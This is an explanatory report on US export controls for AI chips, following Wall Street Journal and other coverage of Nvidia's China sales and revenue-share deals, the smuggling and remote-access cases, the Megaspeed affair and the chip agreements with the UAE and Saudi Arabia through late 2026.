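# The Wall Street Journal's reporting on AI chip export controls, Nvidia and the Gulf deals

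## What do the chip controls restrict, and how does the Journal cover them?

US export controls on AI chips limit which foreign buyers can get the processors used for advanced artificial intelligence, most of which Nvidia designs. Washington has barred the sale of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, and since 2023 it has required approval for sales to other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The Wall Street Journal has reported closely on how the government applies and relaxes these rules. Its stories cover Nvidia's lobbying over China, the chip deals with Gulf governments, and the banned chips that still reach Chinese companies.

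The main official concern is military. The 2022 controls were meant to keep Beijing from making gains in AI that could help its armed forces, according to Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) in Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by lawyers at Jenner & Block, lists intelligence collection, weapons development and cyber capabilities as the applications that worry officials. The US also has an interest in keeping its technological and geopolitical lead, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade.

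### Licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls, which cover chips whose performance exceeds thresholds it sets. Sellers need an export licence to ship these chips to a given buyer or country. BIS consults other departments, including State and Defense, and may approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. For some destinations its policy is to presume refusal, so the licence requirement works much like a ban.

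A foreign owner may also need permission to send a chip on to another country. BIS keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of foreign organisations that face especially strict licensing. The chip-design software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million for export-control violations, on top of fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department, according to Fortune (2026). Cadence admitted that employees had transferred sensitive design technology to a Chinese university.

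### Training and inference

AI developers use chips for training and inference. In training, thousands of connected chips run for weeks or months to build a model, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to fit a vast body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Calculating speed and fast links between chips matter most for training, while inference depends more on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

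The debate over weaker chips centers on the difference between training a model and running it, which is called inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier US limits. It performs far fewer calculations per second than the company's best chips of the same generation, which makes it poor for training leading models, but its fast memory makes it fairly good for running them. Supporters of such sales argue that they leave the hardest step, training frontier models, out of China's reach. Opponents reply that inference is valuable in itself. Models that reason at length use a lot of computing power for each answer, and developers now run models in bulk to generate data for further training, so the line between training and inference is less clear than it was.

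### Why sales to third countries matter

China can benefit from Nvidia's chips without buying them from the company. Hawkins and colleagues reported that the United States extended its controls to the UAE and other countries in 2023 because it feared that China could obtain leading chips through intermediaries. They found that two years later, China hawks in Washington worried that China might acquire physical chips from the UAE or use the same chips through the cloud.

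Officials use the term "diversion" for passing controlled chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one, which breaks US export law. Remote access means using chips in a foreign data centre over a network, without owning or importing them, and is much harder to prosecute. An export licence governs the shipment of a product, and a Chinese company that rents time on a server in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur has received no shipment. A government that wants to stop such use has to impose conditions on whoever buys the chips.

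### The AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Exceptions to the requirement varied by country.

Jenner & Block describe three tiers. The first covered 18 US allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which faced almost no restrictions. The second covered most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and capped the number of chips they could import. Data-centre operators could raise the caps by meeting strict security and reporting standards, and governments could raise them by reaching an understanding with Washington. The third covered China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which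 could not import any advanced chips.

The rule also required companies from first-tier countries to keep 75 per cent of their AI computing power in those countries if they won permission to build beyond the caps in second-tier countries. It controlled the export of model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, for the most capable models whose developers do not publish them.

The rule took effect on publication, but exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That put the deadline in mid-May 2025, after the next president had taken office.

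The caps in Biden's AI diffusion rule were meant largely to stop Chinese firms from getting chips abroad that they could not import directly, as Axios explained in *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. The rule could also have restricted remote access to chips. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told the Journal that foreign buyers would have had to accept national-security conditions, which could have included a bar on Chinese users (Huang and Lin, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, June 2025). Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, also argued for strong controls.

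Critics thought the rule would drive customers away. Seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April 2025 that it burdened US companies and would push countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. BIS itself, under new leadership, called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and damaging to American innovation. The disagreement is over whether a capped country would accept the American terms or buy AI chips from China's Huawei instead, and this was never tested.

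### The repeal, and what it left in place

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would revoke the rule. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the bureau not to enforce it and promised a replacement. In the meantime, BIS issued new guidance, warning of the consequences of letting Chinese AI models use American chips and listing signs of diversion that sellers should watch for.

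Nvidia had fought the caps since the closing weeks of the Biden administration, and its shares closed more than 3 per cent higher on the day news of the repeal came out, according to Axios. Journal reporters Huang and Lin gave the administration's explanation, that it did not want to put an unnecessary regulatory burden on Nvidia and other US companies. Nvidia told them that having the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure served national security. This evidence makes the company an important party to the repeal but not necessarily its cause, because Gulf governments and the senators were also lobbying for looser limits at the time.

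The repeal removed the caps, but large sales to the Gulf still needed a licence. *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (O'Melveny, 2025) points out that the repeal did not lift the requirement, dating from 2023, to obtain US approval for advanced chips bound for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Because each large sale needed approval, the administration could bargain over the terms country by country.

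### The Journal's reporters and their sources

The Journal's reporters on this subject include Raffaele Huang and Liza Lin, who write from Asia about Chinese technology companies and the chip trade. Lingling Wei covers China's leadership and its dealings with Washington, Amrith Ramkumar covers US technology policy, and Robbie Whelan covers Nvidia and the chip industry. Eliot Brown has reported on Gulf money. Huang and Tracy Qu were 2025 finalists for international reporting in the Livingston Awards, a US journalism prize, with a set of stories titled *China's Chip Evasions*.

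Much of the Journal's reporting relies on unnamed officials, employees, and others "familiar with the matter". Readers cannot judge their motives or how much they saw. The better-supported stories add evidence that an outsider could check. For their June 2025 article, Huang and Lin spoke to people involved in a Chinese company's operation in Malaysia, but also used a corporate registry document and Taiwanese trade statistics, and quoted a former official and an investor by name.

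The Journal's newsroom is separate from its opinion pages, which have their own editors. An editorial for or against chip sales gives the editorial board's view and has no bearing on what the reporters found.

### Banned chips inside China

In July 2024, the Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and it contacted 25 of them. Many said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. Servers with eight chips sold for around $300,000, as Semafor recounted in *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). The quantities were too small for a technology giant but could serve a start-up or a research institute.

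By the following March, traders in China were taking orders for systems with Nvidia's newest chips, according to *Chinese buyers are ordering Nvidia's newest AI chips, defying U.S. curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The story included a similar caveat that the buyers might not get enough chips to build a world-leading AI system.

Sellers' claims about their own stock are weak evidence of how many restricted chips reach China. Other sources support the Journal's central finding that the chips get through, though they don't establish the number. US prosecutors in Florida told a court that one scheme had sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025, Fortune reported. C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition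 by universities and research institutions. In November 2026, Stephanie Yang of Scripps News also reported on purchases by universities that Washington had blacklisted, in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

### Chinese companies using chips abroad

People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become harder by mid-2025, and Chinese developers were turning to data centres outside China. Their main example was a company whose engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of training data. The company had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers trained a model on them and took the results home without any chip entering China. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the matter.

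The same article reports that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. These figures suggest a wider boom, but they don't show who used the hardware. Western companies were renting capacity in the region too.

A clearer case followed in November 2025, when the Journal published *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules*, about INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Indonesian telecommunications group Indosat already had INF Tech lined up as the customer when it bought 32 racks of servers for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 2,304 in total, and President Trump had said China would not get that generation. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to the summary by Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300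 banned Blackwell GPUs*. INF Tech said that it did no research with military applications and complied with US controls, and Nvidia said that its compliance staff had cleared the partners before anything shipped. Tom's Hardware also held that the diffusion rule would have prevented the deal, while Kendler said only that the conditions on buyers could have included a bar on Chinese companies.

In March 2026 the Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported a plan some fifteen times as large. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which could cost more than $2.5 billion. Those figures were for planned hardware, and Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, The Standard noted in *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*.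 The Decoder pointed out in *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* that the administration still refused to let China import chips of this kind, even after relaxing the rules for other chips.

### Megaspeed

The Journal's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, covers both practices. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's partner programme in November 2023, after telling Nvidia that its main customer was the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Joining gave it priority in buying new chips. Megaspeed legally provided Alibaba with computing power from Malaysia, but the Journal reported that it also allegedly sent some servers to a company in Shanghai, which would be diversion. These details come from a summary by The Jerusalem Post, *Alice Huang associate linked to Nvidia chip smuggling network*.

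On 21 November 2026, the Journal reported that Li Ming, a Chinese national, took part in major decisions at Megaspeed, citing people familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026). Singapore prosecutors had charged Li with fraud in February 2025 over servers containing Nvidia chips. The charges do not name Megaspeed, whose managing director until August 2025 was Alice Huang. Megaspeed says that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", and Li's lawyers declined to comment. Nvidia said that it had put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list when the United States and Singapore began investigating in June 2025.

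Bloomberg soon added evidence, reporting that Blackwell equipment had turned up in a data centre in China linked to Alice Huang, including a rack of GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful products (The Business Times, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*). Reuters then reviewed internal Megaspeed records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025, a total that combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, with agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity that run to 2028 (*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, The Straits Times, 2026). A contract for computing capacity does not prove smuggling. The equipment Bloomberg described is more direct evidence of diversion, because Washington had never allowed the sale of Blackwell chips to China.

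## How did Nvidia win the right to sell the H20 in China, and what came of it?

Nvidia lost permission to sell the H20 in China in April 2025 and regained it in July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person. On 11 August Trump said that the US government would take 15 per cent of the revenue, and the Journal published an account of Huang's campaign the same day. The US has since approved a stronger chip, the H200, but China has withheld approval for large-scale imports. In November 2026 a scandal over Huang's ties to a suspected Chinese agent strengthened calls in Congress for tighter limits.

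### The campaign of April to July 2025

The Journal's account starts in April with a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and Nvidia's pledge to invest $500 billion in the United States. Elon Musk, then a White House adviser, argued against Huang's position. By the end of the month, the administration had required a licence for H20 sales to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on stock it could no longer sell, according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025).

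Days earlier, on 9 April, NPR's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) had instead reported that the White House had shelved the restrictions. Its two main sources said officials had worked on the controls for months and could have imposed them that week. One of the two linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centres. A third person blamed some of the earlier delay on a staff shortage at BIS.

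The two accounts are compatible because the pause was short. Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement on 15 April, six days after NPR's report. The dinner and the investment may have delayed the requirement, but they didn't prevent it. NPR could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner, where seats cost $1 million each.

Huang met Trump on 10 July. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also attended, and he agreed with Huang that American companies should keep selling to China. By mid-July the administration had reversed its position and signalled that it would license the H20 again.

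The timing fits the Journal's emphasis on Huang's access to the president, but Trump had another reason to give way. Beijing had cut off exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and defence companies need and of which China supplies about 90 per cent. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that Washington offered the H20 licences as part of its trade truce with Beijing. Huang's lobbying and China's pressure both pushed Trump towards allowing the sales during the same weeks, and their effects can't be separated from the published accounts.

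### The 15 per cent payment

The Financial Times first reported that Nvidia would pay the U.S. government 15 per cent of its H20 sales in China. The Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the money could amount to billions of dollars, according to an excerpt in Legal Insurrection's *Nvidia, AMD to Pay Government 15% of AI Chip Sales to China*. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, reportedly accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

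Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had talked him down to 15, according to *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (Ruwitch, 2025). This is the best-supported step in the Journal's reconstruction because one of the two negotiators described it publicly. Nvidia would not confirm the figure and said only that it follows the government's rules.

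Huang said that about $15 billion of sales were at stake. On that amount, a 15 per cent share comes to $2.25 billion and a 20 per cent share to $3 billion, so negotiating the lower rate would save Nvidia $750 million. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, cites a Wall Street firm's estimate of about $2 billion for the arrangement. Sales on that scale were plausible, since Chinese technology firms had bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to NPR, citing The Information. But they were stockpiling ahead of expected controls, so that quarter is a poor guide to normal demand.

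The legal basis for the payment was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and contributors to a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare said the payment appeared to work as one. Fortune (2025) found no earlier case of the US government demanding a share of export revenue in exchange for market access. Past interventions took other forms, such as seizing steel mills during a strike or buying stakes in banks during a financial crisis.

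By late August the government had not written the payment into any regulation. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 per cent, according to Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*. The company warned in a filing that such a request might expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. It had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July. It also left them out of its forecast for the next quarter, though Kress said they might bring in as much as $5 billion if "geopolitical issues" eased.

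### The arguments for and against selling

Huang and Sacks argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny Huawei a market. Developers write their programs for a particular maker's chips and software, and switching takes time and money. If Nvidia leaves, Chinese companies have to switch, and their orders pay for Huawei's next generation of chips.

Other officials made the same case more bluntly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and said Washington should sell enough chips for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to stop Huawei from building a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

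Critics in both parties reply that the chips strengthen China's AI and therefore its military. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had called for controls on the H20 in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that startled the American industry. DeepSeek had used H20s among other chips. *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI*, an August 2025 essay in The Free Press, warned that lifting the ban would help China in the race for economic control and military dominance.

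Critics also objected that a payment to the Treasury does nothing to reduce any danger the H20 poses to national security. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the payment signalled to China and US allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that the government would now have a financial incentive to grant licences. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thought the deal showed that "political whim" was deciding what China could buy.

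Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told NPR that the H20 was better than many, perhaps most, Chinese chips, and that China could not make enough of its own. Supporters of the sales need the chip to be good enough for Chinese developers to build their work around it but too weak to help China much, and it would be hard for one chip to be both.

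Supporters also assume that Chinese companies would keep buying if they could, but Beijing has tried to discourage them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, after a White House official suggested that chips might carry location tracking to combat smuggling. Chinese officials then warned companies doing government-related work against Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its products had back doors or kill switches. Wang expected private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to keep buying anyway, because they needed the chips to train their models.

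Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, still blames Washington. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that the controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so build up the competitor the United States fears. But he also cites a $47 billion Chinese chip fund, launched in May 2024, and Beijing's campaign against Nvidia purchases, which partly weaken his argument. A government this intent on self-sufficiency will probably pursue it whether or not Washington allows sales, though a ban does give Huawei more customers in the meantime.

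Aaron Ginn argued for selling in *Don't Surrender China's AI Market*, published in the Journal's opinion pages in July 2025. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute replied, also in the Journal, with *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling*, which said supporters of the sales were ignoring decades of experience. The Journal's editorial board opposed the payment, calling it a "willy-nilly shakedown", according to Raw Story's *'It’s not pretty'*.

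### Trump's advisers stop a Blackwell offer

In August Trump hinted that he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip in return for 30 to 50 per cent of the revenue. That autumn Huang asked for permission to sell the new generation of chips in China. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported in November, in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China*, that Trump had wanted to raise the request with Xi Jinping when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

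His advisers talked him out of it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others told him that the sales would threaten national security by improving China's AI data centres. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Lutnick also objected, though Lutnick had defended the H20 three months before. His two positions are consistent if the aim is to sell China only chips well behind the best. Faced with nearly united opposition, Trump did not raise Blackwell at the meeting, where the United States was already preparing to make other concessions to get Chinese rare-earth magnets.

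The Journal attributed this account to current and former administration officials. Officials who won an internal argument have an interest in telling reporters about it, so the story may give the advisers more credit than they deserve. Trump's public remarks in August do support the story's premise that he was willing to negotiate over Blackwell.

### The H200 approval

The advisers' victory did not extend to the H200, which Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. It is the most powerful processor in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and includes the H20. Trump kept Nvidia's top products off limits, but the decision gave China chips at least a generation ahead of its own best, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025).

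The government's share rose to 25 per cent and is now collected as an import tariff. Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer makes the chips, and Washington charges the tariff when they enter the United States for review before going on to China. An import tariff has a basis in trade law that the earlier payment lacked. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, both Democrats, nevertheless called it an unconstitutional export tax and opened an investigation in November 2026, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, a compilation of news coverage.

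In January 2026 BIS put the new policy into a rule. Its default had been to refuse applications to sell the H200 to China. Under the rule, it reviews applications case by case if the applicant meets additional security requirements.

The Journal's editorial board disliked this deal even more than the first. In *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025), it asked why the president would give an adversary a major technological advantage, and joked, "The Indians struck a better deal when they sold Manhattan to the Dutch."

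By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The total covered H200s and a comparable AMD product, and was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had requested. It included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

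Beijing held up many of the sales that the US had approved. It restricted H200 imports to reduce China's reliance on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

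Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China under the policy in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If all of those were H200s and the tariff applied to their full price, the government's share would be about $600 million.

Neither side predicted this outcome well. Chinese companies wanted the chips, as Huang had said they would, but their government limited how many they could have, to protect domestic suppliers. Critics had feared that a large amount of American computing power would reach China, but far fewer chips arrived than Washington had allowed, and American policy was only part of the reason.

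### November 2026

*Who is Alice Huang?* (Cole, 2026) says the New York Times reported in early November 2026 that Beijing had recruited Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director, to gather intelligence on Jensen Huang, with whom she allegedly had an affair. The two are not related. According to the paper, he admitted the affair, and China denies the spying allegation. It says the Times also reported that US officials had briefed Trump the previous year and that he "took no action". By the paper's account, Nvidia's board opened an investigation, and Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November.

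On the day of the resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving towards a consensus on limiting chip exports to China, CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported. Four days later, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at routes to China through third countries. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Semblen. Data centres also need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

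For five countries, the rule restored some of the control the administration had given up by repealing the AI diffusion rule. Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, had written the new rule. Bessent had complained that several departments had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, while Commerce held the power to do it.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. A spokesperson later confirmed that shipments had stopped, although the company's licences remained valid.

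"The proper chip restrictions are in place," Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, adding that the government had curtailed remote access. The day before, the House committee had published its figures on H200 approvals. Those figures concern direct sales, which the new rule on remote access does not address, so his remarks did not answer the committee's main complaint.

### Huang's return

*The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026), the Journal's most detailed contribution that month, reported that Trump had made clear he wanted Huang reinstated. Over 48 hours the president, the vice president and other officials passed on assurances from Todd Blanche of the Justice Department to Nvidia's directors, according to an excerpt on Political Wire. The Journal wrote that no US president had campaigned this way before to "bend a company board to his will".

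Other evidence supports this account. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), reported that Trump had set the effort in motion despite concerns within his national security agencies. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, it acknowledged that its board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", which the board said had left it confident that his return posed no national security risk.

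Trump said the attorney general had assured him that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. He also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export-control compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia has created a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

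The Journal's editorial board was harsher on the president, writing that he was signalling that export controls were "notional" and that national security came second to his political wishes (quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia and Trump’s State Capitalism*, 2026). But the next day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, six related entities and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List. Alibaba called its subsidiary's listing a mistake.

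Huang gave evidence to two House committees behind closed doors on 1 December. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. This is Meeks's account of a private interview, and it does not establish that Megaspeed was responsible. The committee's Republicans said that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company.

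Huang kept to his 2025 argument on the policy. According to *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he warned in his statement that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in, but accepted that the government should not permit every sale. Meeks asked why the administration had not vetted the H200 applications carefully and rejected them. Lutnick has agreed to testify in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

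## What were the UAE and Saudi Arabia promised, and what did they receive?

In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed in outline that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Six months later it allowed G42 and the Saudi state-owned AI company Humain to buy 35,000 each. In July 2026 the Commerce Department waived the licence requirement for G42 until April 2027.

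### The May 2025 agreements

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in mid-May 2025, as his administration was repealing the AI diffusion rule. In Abu Dhabi he attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus that could draw five gigawatts of electrical power. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the campus in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project with American partners. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

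The campus's first cluster is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It will cost about $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

Of the 500,000 chips a year, 400,000 were for American companies working in the UAE and 100,000 for G42, according to Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*. In return, the UAE would invest in American data centres. *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, a Journal story of 28 May 2025 by Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown, reported that G42 would pay for the buildings in Abu Dhabi and then fund a project of similar size in the United States. The story's sources, who were familiar with the arrangement,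 said some details were still unsettled.

Saudi Arabia started with a smaller purchase. It launched Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, shortly before Trump arrived, and announced that it would buy 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. These were GB300s, from the Blackwell generation. Humain later advertised 600,000 chips over three years, a figure that Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) traces to a company press release.

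### Musk's attempt to stop the OpenAI deal

Mattioli and colleagues reported that Elon Musk tried to derail Stargate UAE unless it included his AI company, xAI. He warned G42 officials on a call that Trump would not approve the plan without xAI, according to people familiar with the matter. White House officials told the Journal that Musk had grown angry when he learned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and Musk's former co-founder, would be on the Gulf trip. Musk then joined the trip.

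Trump and his officials reviewed the terms after Musk complained, and decided to go ahead. The announcement came on 22 May, a week later than they had first hoped. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt called it "another great deal for the American people" and did not address the account of Musk's role. A senior White House official said Musk had raised concerns about fairness to all AI companies. Musk did not respond to the Journal.

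CNBC's *Musk-Altman AI rivalry is complicating Trump’s dealmaking in Middle East* confirmed the main points, including Musk's warning and a delay of several days, through a person familiar with the matter. That source was also anonymous and may have been one of the Journal's, so the confirmation is weaker than a document would be. But the senior official conceded that Musk objected, which supports both reports.

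Musk did not get a place in the first cluster, but according to the Journal's sources, xAI was already on a shortlist of American companies conditionally approved to buy most of the 500,000 chips. MGX, an investment fund of Tahnoon's, had also put money into xAI the previous December.

### Why the chips were delayed

The UAE still needed American approval for its chips after the diffusion rule's repeal. On 16 July 2025 the Journal's *National-Security Concerns Tie Up Trump’s U.A.E. Chips Deal* reported that some officials were holding up the agreement because they feared China could get access to the chips.

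They objected mainly to direct sales to G42. They worried that chips could reach China through the company or through other people and institutions in the UAE, according to the summary in The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Chip Exports to UAE Led by Trump Stalled*. The Commerce Department had no plans to approve G42's share but had not ruled out doing so later. Removing that share from the agreement risked angering the Emiratis. David Sacks, who had championed the deal, called the fear of leaks "hugely exaggerated" and said that competitors would supply the technology if America didn't.

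By October the Journal had reported a different obstacle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to finalise their American investments before his department released any chips, according to *Delays to Trump’s U.A.E. Chips Deal Frustrate Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, by Brian Schwartz, Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey. Lutnick had supported the deal at first, according to TipRanks's summary. Wallstreetcn's *Loud thunder but little rain?* (2025) reported that the UAE was to invest at least $1 billion by the end of the year in exchange for at least $1 billion of chips, but had not yet done so.

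The delay frustrated both Sacks and Jensen Huang. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*, the White House replied that Sacks and Lutnick were both "working diligently", and an Nvidia executive reportedly said the company had no concerns. investingLive's summary of the October story lists the UAE's ties to China, the explanation given in July, as a further complication.

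Within about a week, Bloomberg reported that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, after the Emiratis made concrete plans to invest a matching sum, according to Arabian Business. The licences covered American customers in the UAE but not G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 responded by advertising its "gold-standard" protections against diversion to China. Lutnick's demand for investment therefore seems to have been the main obstacle for the American companies. For G42, an investment plan was not enough, because officials still had doubts about the company itself.

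### What Washington approved and what arrived

On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security estimates that this many chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country.

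| Buyer | Planned or announced | Licensed in October and November 2025 | Reported deliveries before the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies in the UAE | Up to 400,000 chips a year | Chips worth several billion dollars | No figure |
| G42 | Up to 100,000 chips a year | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | A first batch of unstated size |
| Humain | 18,000 chips, later 600,000 over three years | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Some Blackwell chips, from December 2025 |

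G42's licence covered about a third of one year's planned allocation. Humain's was nearly double its first announced purchase but only 6 per cent of its later target. Deliveries lagged behind the licences. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador in Washington did not confirm until May 2026, a year after the agreement, that a first batch of chips had reached the UAE.

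### The rule of July 2026

BIS changed the UAE's legal status on 10 July 2026. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), the Journal reported that Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began that February.

BIS sorts countries into groups that help determine which exports need a licence. The UAE had been in two restrictive groups, D:3 and D:4, based on concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a new rule in the Federal Register, moves the country from both groups to A:5, a group of close American partners that includes Japan, South Korea and many European countries. The Emirati government and approved companies can now receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licences.

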